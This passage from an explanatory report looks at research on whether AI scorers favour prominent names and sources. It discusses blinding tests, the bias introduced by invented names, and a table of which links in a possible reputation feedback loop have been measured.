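Hiding names would show how much of a score depends on reputation, and the closest tests had mixed results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, hiding an item's source weakened the agents' preferences, and relabelling an item with a favoured source made agents choose it more often. But in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, models still favoured the same few papers when they couldn't see the real authors, journals or citation counts.

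Replacing a real name with an invented one can also add a small bias. The invented surnames and reassigned years explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames, which were random. The effect was about half as large in GPT-4.1 mini. Showing the scorer no name at all would probably work better.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI scored the same person's claims with and without the name. Such a test would be hardest to run for the most prominent people, because a model might recognise a well-known claim or story even without the name.

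### Which links researchers have measured

| Link in the loop | Closest measurement | What is still an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models favour prominent work | They choose more highly cited papers than human authors do | That they also rate prominent people as more reliable |
| A source's reputation can outweigh the evidence | A newspaper's name affected credibility more than the quality of the sourcing did | That a famous writer's name has the same effect |
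| AI verdicts change what people do | Labels changed beliefs about headlines but had little effect on stated willingness to share | That a person's score changes the size of their audience |
| Extra attention raises the next score | None, only theory about recommendation software | The whole link |

Without the last link, a scorer could favour famous people for years, but their advantage would stay constant, much like the bonus point for high-karma users on Slashdot.

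How quickly extra attention could affect a score depends on the scorer's design. A model that relies on its training data would reflect a writer's new fame only after its developer trained a new version, which could take months. A scorer that searches the web could find new articles about the writer within days, including articles that quote the last score it gave.
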